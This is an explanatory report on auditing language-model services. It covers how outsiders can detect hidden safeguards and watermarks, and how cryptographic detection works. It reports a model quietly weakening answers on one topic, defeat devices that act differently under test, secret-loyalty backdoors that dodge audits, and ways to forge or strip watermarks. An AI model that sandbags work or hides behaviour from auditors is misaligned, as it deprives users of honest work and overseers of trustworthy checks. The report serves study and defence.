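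Across seven open-weight models, the typical run of each test gave a positive result only when the model had the matching kind of watermark. The tests seldom missed a matching watermark, but the red-green test typically missed two of the eight red-green variants on Qwen2-7B. The red-green test also detected Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B, once the tester had matched the number of preceding tokens the watermark used. Anthropic describes its watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, so the red-green test would be a natural one to try on Claude, though Anthropic's changes could affect the result.

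Gloaguen and colleagues found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. That counts against the three families of watermark they tested for, but they acknowledge that a developer could use a scheme based on a new idea. A positive result would support the claim that a service uses a watermark, but not the claim that a particular essay or email carries it, which takes the secret key to check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about model equality tests, which can confirm that many answers look right overall but not that any one of them is correct.

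### Rare interventions

Fable 5's original safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If a tester could draw *n* requests at random from that traffic, her chance of getting at least one affected request would be

*1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ*

An outsider who could sample customers' requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. In practice she can't sample other customers' requests and has to write her own. She could send a million prompts about recipes and never trigger it. But if she knew roughly what it targeted, and a third of her questions about training frontier models triggered it, eight questions would be enough for the same 95% chance.

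An outsider would still have to recognise a weakened answer. Suppose the unmodified model solves 60% of a set of hard chip-design problems and the weakened one solves 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need about 100 answers from each model. In general traffic, where the safeguard would lower the average only from 60% to 59.994%, she would need about a billion from each.

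Both calculations assume she has an unmodified model to compare with. Fable 5 had the hidden safeguard from its first day on sale, so there were no earlier answers to use. Vetted customers of Mythos 5, which has the same weights, might have been able to make the comparison if Anthropic had left the safeguard off for them.

A tester who has no clean model for comparison can ask the service for similar work in two forms, only one of which should trigger the safeguard, and compare the answers. She might ask how to split a language model across 512 chips and then how to split a weather simulation across them. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems whose behaviour changes when they detect a test or some other trigger, lists a related method that compares responses by language across 145 questions and nine models. But the answers may differ simply because the model is worse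 at one of the two tasks, or was trained on less text in one of the languages.

Some audits from 2026 are designed to work without a reference model. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) looks for providers that secretly lengthen answers to charge for more tokens. Its test compares the lengths of the answers to a question and to a modified version of that question. In most settings, the test outperformed two methods that need reference data. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a reference-free audit of how much reasoning effort a service applies.

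Such audits are suited to catching providers that cheat for money, because those providers have to alter a large share of their answers to make cheating worthwhile. A safeguard can do everything its developer wants while acting on 0.03% of requests, less than one six-hundredth of the 20% that defeated the MMD test. The main comparison in the token-inflation audit used 20 questions. If each had a 0.03% chance of triggering an intervention, the audit would have a 0.6% chance of encountering at least one.

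Hidden behaviour is much easier to find when testers know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one person under narrow conditions, and a set of standard black-box techniques exposed the behaviour only when the auditor knew who that person was. Anthropic's system card gave testers a comparable advantage by naming the targeted kind of work, frontier model development. Otherwise, they would have had little reason to choose that subject over others a developer might restrict.

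### Watermarks that querying cannot reveal

More queries, better prompts and a clean copy of the model would help with a rare safeguard, but they wouldn't reveal every watermark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define a watermark as undetectable if, for every efficient testing program *D*,

*|Pr[D(M, M) = 1] − Pr[D(M, W) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)*

Here *M* is the original model, and *W* is the same model watermarked with a randomly chosen key. The program can send any prompts it likes to both systems, choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers, and then outputs 1 or 0. The security parameter *λ* can be thought of as the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *λ*, and negl(*λ*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. So the program is almost equally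 likely to output 1 whether or not its second system is watermarked. This holds even though the program can query the original model for comparison, which an outside tester of Claude could not expect to do.

Christ and colleagues proved that such a watermark exists for any language model if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on their existence, which nobody has proved. Someone with the key can still detect the watermark in any answer that involved enough random choices, and text written without the key has a negligible chance of testing positive.

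Their construction treats text as a string of bits. If the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1, the server uses the key to generate a number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is at most 0.7. The bit keeps its original probability, but the key holder can regenerate the numbers and check that the text follows them. Reusing the same numbers would produce repeated answers, which is how outsiders can detect fixed-sampling watermarks. The server therefore starts each answer with ordinary randomness. Once this opening is unpredictable enough, the server combines it with the key to generate the remaining numbers. Two answers almost never share such an opening, so the numbers look fresh each time.

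Short or predictable answers can go unmarked, because the server starts watermarking only after the text has supplied enough unpredictability. A token that had a one-in-four chance of appearing contributes two bits, and a token that was certain to appear contributes none. If the server waits for 128 bits and the text averages one bit per token, the first 128 tokens carry no watermark. A one-word answer like "Principia" never carries one. Christ and colleagues show that every undetectable scheme has this limitation, because changing a predictable answer would expose the watermark.

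Gloaguen and colleagues consider the scheme impractical so far, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tried a simpler watermark that also waits for unpredictable text. It was harder for outsiders to detect, but it also made the key holder's detector less reliable. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) describes another undetectable scheme, which relies on a different mathematical assumption. It also lists several well-known watermarks that don't meet the definition of undetectable, including the original red-green one.

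A developer that proved it used an undetectable watermark would have strong evidence for the effect claim that the watermark leaves quality unchanged. As *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, points out, such a watermark can't reduce quality by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, since a tester could use that measure to detect it. Querying can't prove that the developer used such a watermark, or confirm an absence claim that covers watermarks, because the service would look the same with or without one.

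The theorem doesn't protect a safeguard like Fable 5's from detection. A safeguard that makes answers worse has to change them noticeably, so a tester with the right prompts and an unmodified model for comparison could find it. Hidden behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is harder to rule out, and cryptographers have used related methods to build undetectable backdoors into neural networks.

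## Secret-key watermarks and proofs that a detection result is correct

Only someone with the key can test a text for a secret-key watermark, so everyone else has to trust the key holder's result. Cryptographers have found ways to check that result without revealing the key. Their methods follow the watermark's arithmetic step by step, so it helps to understand that arithmetic first.

### Red and green lists

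In the red-green design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the server hashes the preceding token together with a secret key before it chooses each new token. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share *γ* of all tokens, and a red list. Then it adds a constant *δ* to the score of every green token. If *zₖ* is the original score of a green token *k*, its new probability at temperature 1 is

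*pₖ = exp(zₖ + δ) / (Σ_green exp(zᵢ + δ) + Σ_red exp(zᵢ))*

Suppose the model would write "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, and *δ* is 2. The probability of "overcast" rises to 91.7% if only "overcast" is green, and falls to 16.9% if only "grey" is green. The lists have little effect on a word that is almost certain to be chosen. A probability of 99.9% falls only to 99.3% when the word is red and every alternative is green.

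The key holder detects the mark by rebuilding the lists and counting green tokens, which doesn't require the language model. With *g* green tokens out of *n*, the test statistic is

*S = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))*

For 200 tokens and *γ* = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A threshold of *S* = 4 requires more than 128 green tokens and wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In the original experiment, marked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% exceeded the threshold. The misses were mostly predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised.

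Repetition can skew the detector's result. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one random assignment. The detector should therefore count each distinct pair only once.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, changes how the server draws a token without changing the scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the draw as a knockout tournament. The server hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed. In a three-round version, the seed determines three scoring functions that each give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.

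The server then draws eight candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties are broken at random. The server repeats this for the four winners using the second function, and for the remaining two using the third. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

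Google DeepMind generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need about a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the odds directly, one round at a time. If *p(x)* is a token's probability before a round, *g(x)* is its score, and *G* is the total probability of all tokens that score 1, then its probability after the round is

*p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G)*

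In the earlier example, "overcast" starts with a probability of 60% and "grey" with 40%. After one round, if only "overcast" scores 1, its probability rises to 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 84%. If only "grey" scores 1, the probability of "overcast" falls to 0.6 × (1 + 0 − 0.4) = 36%. If both score 0 or both score 1, it stays at 60%. These four combinations are equally likely, so the average for "overcast" is exactly 60%. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion. The red-green scheme lacks it, and "overcast" averages 57.1% under that scheme with the numbers above.

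To detect the mark, the key holder averages the scores of all the tokens in a text over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the one-round example, the chosen word scores 1 62% of the time. A word the model was certain to write scores 1 half the time, so it adds no evidence.

A watermark can preserve each token's average probability and still make a set of answers less varied. Dathathri and colleagues can extend the guarantee from single tokens to whole answers, or to several answers at once, by switching the watermark off when the preceding tokens have already occurred. The stronger guarantees make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. They chose the guarantee for one answer at a time and accepted somewhat less variety between answers. They used this setting in their live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Another setting puts more than two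 candidates in each match, which strengthens the watermark but reduces quality to some extent.

### Claude's watermark and the EU rules

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and has since extended it to older models and to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says the mark has no practical effect on quality and carries no identifying information. It also says that a positive result gives a likelihood that Claude had some part in a text but can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that a negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text.

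Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark also covers text Claude has only proofread, which the EU AI Act exempts. According to Anthropic, a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's own word choices for a detector to find the watermark. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the law behind the watermark, took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to meet these duties. GeekWire counts about 190 signatories, but only 82 signed the section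 on marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that keeps its key secret can let others detect its text only by running a service that checks text for them. Anthropic presents its private preview as meeting its commitments under the Code. Besides the regulators, journalists and researchers mentioned earlier, the preview is open to law enforcement, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own Claude output. Anyone can check an image file from Claude with a free tool, because the file carries a signed label instead of a secret pattern. California requires large providers to offer the public a free detector for images, video and audio,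 but not for text.

### A security company's test of side effects

The most direct challenge to the claim that the watermark has no practical effect comes from Lasso Security. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they behave unpredictably. In September 2026 it published a test of SynthID-Text on six models, using the non-distorting setting. The test compared how the models refused harmful requests and called software tools with and without the watermark. Some of the harmful requests came with a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions.

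Lasso Security found changes in both kinds of behaviour, including weaker refusals under prompt injection. The size of the effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, the watermark changed more decisions than changing the temperature did. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports figures from the study showing that, under prompt injection, the share of changed decisions for Google's Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

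A changed decision isn't necessarily worse. Two unwatermarked runs also disagree sometimes, because the server draws tokens at random. If ten requests switch from refusal to compliance and ten others switch the other way, the refusal rate stays the same although twenty decisions have changed, so Lasso reports both the net result and the disagreements. The 12.5-point rise is a net change for the worse, but it is the largest change among many comparisons, so chance may account for part of it.

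The results are consistent with the mathematics of tournament sampling, because non-distortion holds only on average over keys. If the four tokens before the reply to a borderline request are always the same, a single key biases the choice between refusing and complying in the same direction every time. After 30 tournament rounds, the choice is usually almost fixed.

Other evidence is more favourable to watermarks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse. The French developer Mistral tested a different non-distorting watermark, described in its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, and found no significant difference on quality and agent benchmarks. However, benchmark averages can hide changes that cancel out, and an agent can write well and still call the wrong tool. The internal tests Anthropic describes covered content,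 creativity and readability. Repeating Lasso's comparison on Claude would require turning the watermark off, which only Anthropic can do.

### The key holder as judge

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a leaked memo came from Claude. It has to send the memo to Anthropic, which uses a secret key to check it for a watermark. If the true result would embarrass Anthropic, the company could run the test with a different key and report that it found no watermark, and the newspaper couldn't tell. Even if Anthropic ran the test honestly, it couldn't easily prove that, because publishing the key would help others remove or forge the watermark.

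A court would face the same difficulty. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) assessed three text watermarks, including an implementation of SynthID-Text, against the Daubert criteria, which US courts use to decide whether to admit expert evidence. It concluded that AI watermark evidence is not ready for forensic use.

Between 2001 and 2003, Adelsbach, Sadeghi and Katzenbeisser developed zero-knowledge detectors that addressed this problem for images and other media. VOW and PVMark apply this kind of checking to text from language models in different ways.

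### VOW: detection without showing the text

VOW lets a verifier run the statistical test herself while the developer keeps the key and never sees her text. It relies on a **verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function**. A pseudorandom function turns an input and a key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. VOW's function is oblivious because the key holder calculates the number without learning the input, and verifiable because the key holder proves that it used the right key.

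Before using the watermark, the developer signs and publishes a setup record. It contains the rules for dividing text into tokens, the green share *γ*, the exact statistical test and its false-positive rate, the outputs the developer promises to mark, and a public key that commits the developer to the secret key. Because the record is already public, the developer can't later switch to another test or key to get the result it wants for a particular text.

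VOW uses a red-green watermark with a simpler colour rule. The function maps each token and the two before it to a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if that number is below *γ*. The verifier can therefore ask about one token at a time without needing the whole green list.

She blinds her question to hide it from the service. In a toy version, all multiplication is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Suppose her token and its context correspond to the number 3. She picks a random exponent, 4, and computes 3⁴ = 81, which has remainder 12, so she sends 12. The service raises 12 to its secret exponent, 7, and returns 16. She cubes 16 and gets 2, which is 3⁷, the answer she would have got by sending her original number. Cubing removes the blinding because 4 × 3 = 12, and in this set of numbers raising to the 12th power is the same as raising to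 the first. The service received only 12, which it could equally have received for any other input with a different random exponent. A final hash turns her 2 into the number that determines the colour.

She also needs to know that the service really used the exponent 7. The setup record contains a public key made with the same exponent, such as 2⁷, which leaves a remainder of 13. The service proves in zero knowledge that the same exponent turns 2 into 13 and 12 into 16. A single batched proof covers every token in the text. The service can still refuse to answer, but if any answer it gives is wrong, the proof fails except with negligible probability, and she stops.

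The rest happens on her own computer. If *n* distinct pairs of token and context contain *g* green ones, the chance that unmarked text would contain at least that many is

*P(X ≥ g) = Σₖ₌g…n C(n, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose the leaked memo has 200 distinct pairs, *γ* is 0.5, and the setup record allows one false positive in 100,000. The chance of 130 or more green pairs is about 1.3 in 100,000, which is slightly too high. For 131 or more it is about 0.69 in 100,000, so the memo tests positive from 131 upwards. With 130, the verifier has to report a negative result, however suspicious she finds it.

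At this false-positive rate, Luan and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens and 93.6% of marked texts of 100 tokens. They also ran the detector on a million unmarked texts and got six false positives, fewer than the expected ten. The verifier can keep a transcript of the exchange and show it to a court along with the text. Anyone can then recompute the result from the setup record without asking the developer.

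Detection with VOW is fast and transfers little data. The calculations for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, and the exchange transferred about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself. Generation slowed from 25 to 31 milliseconds per token when the server handled one request, and from 33 to 80 when it handled 32 at once. The watermark also lowered the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 81.1% to 78.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on a programming test. A developer that adopted VOW to support a presence claim would therefore find the effect claim harder to support. VOW also works only with red-green watermarks of this kind, so Anthropic couldn't simply add it to Claude's watermark.

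A positive result can also be forged. Someone without the key can write a text with any language model and ask the service for the colour of the most likely next token. If it is red, the forger tries the second most likely. With *γ* = 0.5, about three-quarters of the tokens end up green. Luan and colleagues made 1,000 texts of 300 pairs this way, using about 450 queries for each, and all of them tested positive. By a standard measure, the texts were nearly as fluent as ordinary watermarked text. VOW's blinding stops the service from seeing customers' texts, so it can't look for these step-by-step queries, but it can still limit the number of queries per account.

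Removing the mark is even easier. After a language model paraphrased the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than one in ten of them, even when the team allowed a false-positive rate of 1%. None of the other watermarks the team compared remained reliably detectable either. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about any text that someone may have rewritten.

### PVMark: a proof about the whole calculation

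In the other approach, the developer does the counting and proves that it counted correctly. In *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025), the developer publishes a hash commitment to its key in advance. In a dispute, the developer runs the detector on the text and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the reported count follows from the text and the committed key. The verifier puts this count into the public formula and compares the result with the threshold. If the developer tried to disown a text by using another key, the proof would fail.

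For a red-green watermark, the proof has to cover three operations for each token: hashing the key and context to get a seed, hashing the seed with the token to get a number, and checking whether that number is below the threshold for green. The prover then counts the green tokens. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 don't suit the arithmetic that these proofs use, so PVMark replaces them with functions designed for it, including Poseidon. The server has to use the same functions when it generates the text, so a developer can't add PVMark to text it has already marked with a different function.

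Duan and colleagues built versions for a red-green watermark, for SynthID-Text and for a watermark that carries a short message. They tried the proof systems Groth16, PlonK, halo2 and Nova. Nova was fastest for long texts because it combines many small steps of the same kind into one before proving the result. For 2,000 tokens, setup and proof took about 30 seconds for the red-green watermark and 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, which needs 30 scores per token instead of one. With PlonK, the SynthID-Text version needed more memory than the team had for its larger tests. Checking a proof never took more than two seconds. For a 200-token text with the red-green watermark, proof sizes ranged from 0.8 kilobytes with Groth16 to 14 kilobytes with halo2, and Nova's proofs were a little over 10 kilobytes.

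Three minutes is a long wait for an ordinary query but hardly matters in a lawsuit. PVMark also covers the family of watermarks that Claude uses. Its main drawback is that the developer and everyone who checks the proof see the text. An organisation testing a confidential report would therefore prefer VOW, while a developer that wants to convince the public about a published article could use PVMark.

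PVMark reveals less about the key in each test because the verifier learns a total instead of the colour of every token. If two texts differ in a single pair, their exact totals can still reveal that pair's colour, but the developer sees the texts and can refuse near-copies.

### What a correct result leaves open

VOW and PVMark prove what a stated key finds in a stated text, but not that the developer marks all the output it says it marks. A verifier can test that claim by collecting answers from every product and running the detector on each answer. Testing every product matters because a developer may watermark only some of them. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, by the Zurich research group ETH SRI, found no reliable evidence of Google's watermark in answers from the Gemini 1.5 API. This was consistent with what Google had said about where it used the watermark, but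 someone who had heard only that "Gemini is watermarked" might have expected otherwise.

Sampling can reveal a large gap in coverage but not a small one. If a detector catches 99.4% of marked 200-token answers, it should miss about 60 in 10,000. If a developer left 5% of its answers unmarked, the same sample would contain about 557 negatives, which is easy to notice. If it left 0.03% unmarked, the share of traffic that Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected, there would be only about three more negatives than the expected 60.

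A correct result also doesn't show that the developer's model wrote the text. An employee or thief with a copy of the key could apply the watermark to text from any open-weight model, and an honest audit would attribute that text to the developer. In VOW, the detection and generation services hold the same key, so it could leak from either. Luan and colleagues treat a positive result as evidence of origin only if the key stays inside the declared system and nobody used the detector to construct the text.

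A second key is the hardest thing to rule out. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user. But suppose a developer ran the 30 declared tournament rounds with its published commitment and added one earlier round with a different key for each customer. The declared watermark would still be present, and a proof about it would still be valid. If every word choice were as open as the one between "overcast" and "grey", the right customer's key would give an average score of 62% in the extra round, against 50% for anyone else's. After about 430 such choices, the right key's average would be five standard deviations above chance. A wrong customer's key would reach that level about once in 3.5 million tries. Real text has many more predictable words, so identifying the customer would take a longer passage.

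A developer can also have a good reason to use several keys. In Mistral's watermark, the server picks one of several hidden sets of keys at random for each request, so that repeated prompts get more varied answers. Mistral tested up to 64 sets. If a developer assigned the sets by customer instead of at random, it could sort its customers into 64 groups. Publishing a commitment to all the keys wouldn't rule this out. The developer would also have to commit to the rule for choosing among them and provide evidence that the server follows it.

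Comparing the answers two accounts receive can reveal different models, and it is also a partial check for different keys. If the accounts share one key, or the server picks at random among several keys, their answers should show the same preferences when both send the same prompts many times. A customer-specific key would change those preferences for some prompts, which a large enough test could detect. The test would find nothing if the watermark were undetectable, like the one Christ and colleagues designed, even if every customer had a different key.

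## Public-key watermarks that anyone can detect

VOW, the system by Luan and colleagues, and PVMark let outsiders check a developer's detection results, but the developer has to take part in every test. With a public-key watermark, the developer inserts the watermark with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, so anyone can run the detector on their own computer without the developer's help.

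Publishing the key of an ordinary watermark would let anyone detect the watermark, but also forge it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by hiding a digital signature in the answer.

### A signature hidden in the choice of words

The server lets the model write a short opening block as usual, hashes it, and signs the hash with the secret key. Each later block carries the next bit of the signature. To embed a bit, the server draws a candidate block from the model and hashes it to a single 0 or 1. It keeps the block if the result matches the bit and otherwise draws another. This procedure, known as rejection sampling, takes about two attempts per bit.

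Before embedding the signature, the server adds error correction and a mask. If *t* is the opening block, the embedded string is

*c = H₂(t) ⊕ Encode(Sign(H₁(t)))*

where *H₁* and *H₂* are hash functions, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The mask *H₂(t)* makes the bits look random, so that regular patterns in the encoded signature don't influence the text. Anyone with the public key can recompute the mask from the opening block and remove it.

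A toy version uses a three-bit signature and no error correction. The opening block is "The morning was", its signature is 110 and its mask is 011, so the server has to embed 101. The server counts the letters in each block instead of using a real hash function, with an odd count giving 1 and an even count giving 0. The model first generates "overcast and", which has 11 letters and gives the required 1. It then generates "cold, with", which has 8 letters and gives the required 0. The third block must give 1, so the server rejects "a light breeze", which has 12 letters, and accepts "a bitter wind", which has 11. The finished text is "The morning was overcast and cold, with a bitter wind".

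A reader who counts the letters gets 101, removes the mask to recover 110, and uses the public key to check that 110 is a valid signature on "The morning was". If she doesn't know where the signed block begins, her software can try every possible starting point. A three-bit signature would match one random text in eight, but a real signature has hundreds of bits, so accidental matches don't happen in practice.

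Sometimes the server has almost no choice about the next word. Fairoze and colleagues borrow the example "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", after which the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" gives the wrong bit, the server could keep drawing for a very long time. It therefore stops after a set number of attempts, keeps the closest candidate, and relies on an error-correcting code to repair the wrong bit during detection. The simplest code writes every bit three times, so 1 becomes 111, and a reader who finds 101 takes the majority and still reads 1. The code used in the experiments added fewer bits, lengthening the embedded string from 328 bits to 360, and could repair two errors.

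### Unforgeability and distortion-freeness

A watermark is unforgeable, by the definition Fairoze and colleagues use, if every efficient attacker fails at the following task. He gets the public key and as many watermarked texts *t₁, t₂, …* as he has time to request, and has to produce a new text *t′* that the detector accepts. The requirement is

*Pr[Detect(t′) = true and t′ shares no run of δ tokens with t₁, t₂, …] ≤ negl(λ)*

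where negl(*λ*) is a negligible quantity, as in the definition of an undetectable watermark. The detector accepts a text only if it contains a valid signature on one of its blocks. If that block is new, the attacker must have forged the signature, which is infeasible for a secure signature scheme.

In this scheme, the length *δ* equals the length of the signed block, which was only 16 or 32 characters in the experiments. Someone could copy one signed block and its signature from a genuine answer, then embed the same signature bits in different text, because embedding them takes only public information. The detector would accept the result, and the definition doesn't count it as a forgery. The developer can make such copying more conspicuous by choosing a longer signed block, but the signature still wouldn't cover the blocks that carry it.

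**Distortion-freeness** means that no efficient program without the public key can tell the watermarked model from the original, except with a small advantage *ε*. The definition follows the one for undetectable watermarks by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Rejection sampling meets it if blocks that hash to 0 and blocks that hash to 1 each have a total probability of one half. Half the time, the server has to embed the bit that a given block hashes to. If the block's original probability is *p*, the server then draws it with probability 2*p*, so its overall probability is still ½ × 2*p* = *p*.

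The split is nearly even only if each block has many possible wordings. The proof assumes that no wording has a probability above 2^(−α), and *ε* shrinks exponentially as *α* grows. This assumption fails for predictable text. If one wording has a 90% probability and the hash splits the other 10% evenly, the server picks the likely wording only about 47% of the time, because half the time that wording hashes to the wrong bit. Error correction can limit the damage in only a couple of places per signature.

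Huang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* that distortion-freeness can't hold against someone who has the public key, since they can use the detector to tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. Like undetectability, distortion-freeness still supports an effect claim about quality if the quality test doesn't use the key and the assumption about wording holds.

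### Length, speed and quality

The main practical drawback is that a signature of this kind needs a long text, and most chat answers are too short. Fairoze and colleagues needed about 1,000 tokens to embed one signature with 16-character blocks, and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks carrying two bits each. They also had to prevent the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete. VOW, by comparison, works well on texts of 200 tokens.

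A developer can shorten the text by putting more bits in each block, but then has to discard more candidates. On average, the number of characters the model has to generate is

*E = 2^β · (λ/β) · ℓ*

where *β* is the number of bits per block, *λ* is here the number of bits to embed, and *ℓ* is the number of characters per block. For 328 bits and 16-character blocks, one bit per block takes 328 blocks and about 10,500 generated characters. Four bits per block would take only 82 blocks but about 21,000 generated characters. Each block would also need more possible wordings.

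Detection with the public-key scheme took about 0.01 seconds on text from the open model Mistral 7B, against 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme by Christ and colleagues. The faster time assumes that the signature's starting position is known. Searching for it would add time, especially on longer texts. The public-key scheme generated text about twice as fast as the secret-key one, but more slowly than the model without a watermark. In tests on another model, OPT-2.7B, error correction helped most with prompts on which the server had been getting stuck. The team also produced sample texts with the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

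To test quality, Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 texts for each setting on a scale from 0 to 100. The average grades for watermarked and ordinary text all fell between 27 and 40, with no significant difference. But grades within each group varied so widely that the test could easily have missed a modest loss of quality. The mathematical argument is better evidence, as long as the model has enough choice of words.

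### A trained detector instead of a signature

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses two small neural networks instead of a signature. The first, which the developer keeps secret, takes the previous four tokens and a candidate for the next one, and classifies the candidate as green or not. The server then raises the scores of green tokens, as in a red-green watermark. The developer publishes the second network, which takes a whole text and outputs only whether it carries the watermark.

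This system, called UPV, works on much shorter texts. On passages of about 200 tokens from GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed watermarks and false alarms, ranged from 97.5% to 99.8%. The secret network has 43,000 parameters and added about one millisecond to the 30 milliseconds GPT-2 takes per token. The secret network and the detector share the part that turns tokens into lists of numbers. When they didn't share it, the F1 score fell by an average of 72 percentage points.

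The evidence for unforgeability is UPV's weak point. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily work out the colours of a text's tokens from a single verdict on the whole text. They tried to train a copy of the secret network from the public one, and the copy did no better than chance once the network read enough tokens at a time. But this shows only that the attacks they tried failed, and a better one might succeed. Like other red-green watermarks, UPV also isn't guaranteed to be distortion-free.

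### Signatures that survive small edits

Changing one character of the signed block invalidates an ordinary signature. In the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, editing a later block is almost as damaging. Each hash also depends on the earlier blocks, so about half the bits after the edit come out wrong. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if the text keeps an unbroken stretch twice as long as one signed block plus its signature, or about 2,000 tokens at the shorter setting.

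*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) replaces the ordinary hash with a property-preserving hash, a short string that reveals whether two texts are close to each other. The developer signs this hash of each block and embeds both the hash and the signature in the next block. A verifier checks the signature and then checks whether her block is close to the signed one, so a text still passes after small changes but fails if it is far from everything the developer signed.

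The verifier can also use the same hash to find the edits. If the original block was 10110 and someone changed it to 10010, the verifier can compute the difference, 00100, and use it to restore the original. Lin and colleagues call this recoverability. Suppose someone replaces one name in a memo that a model wrote with another of the same length. The edited memo would still test positive, but a newspaper could recover the original wording and see that the model had written a different name. This is useful because no mathematical measure of closeness can distinguish edits that change the meaning from those that don't.

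Chaining the blocks also ties the signatures to more of the text. Every block except the last has to be close to the corresponding block of a single genuine answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the last block because no later block carries its signature.

Lin and colleagues have proved these properties but have not built a working system. Their closeness measure counts only substitutions, so one inserted word can shift everything after it and break the match. In the public-key version, the share of changed bits that the scheme tolerates also shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow longer. This version could therefore help with a lightly altered memo, but not with a paraphrased one.

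### Why public detection makes edits easier

A public detector makes sensitivity attacks easier, because an editor can test each change on their own computer and stop as soon as the result is negative. This preserves more of the original than guessing how much editing is enough. When Liu and colleagues tested whether UPV's watermark survived rewriting, they assumed the editor had no detector, because having one would make removal easy, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with publishing the detector.

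How much a detector helps depends on what it reveals. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) measured this for several statistical watermarks. The table shows the results for Gumbel-max, a common design that preserves each token's average probability. The word edits changed up to about a tenth of the text.

| What the attacker can see | Removed by rewriting | Removed by word edits | Forged by word edits |
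|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no result | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no detector made watermarks somewhat easier to remove, but rewriting already removed them from most texts without one. The detector hardly helped with forging watermarks, whereas token scores made forgery practical.

Milis and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, propose a watermark with two keys, one public and one secret. The server chooses between them at random for each token. An attacker who uses the public detector changes the public key's score more than the secret key's, and the developer can test for the imbalance. This catches many forgeries, but the most successful attack in their main comparison, which used token scores and tried to keep the imbalance small, still got 44.7% of forged texts past both of the developer's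 tests. The method also works with SynthID-Text, so a developer such as Anthropic could adopt it more easily than a hidden signature. But the final decision on a disputed text would again depend on a secret key.

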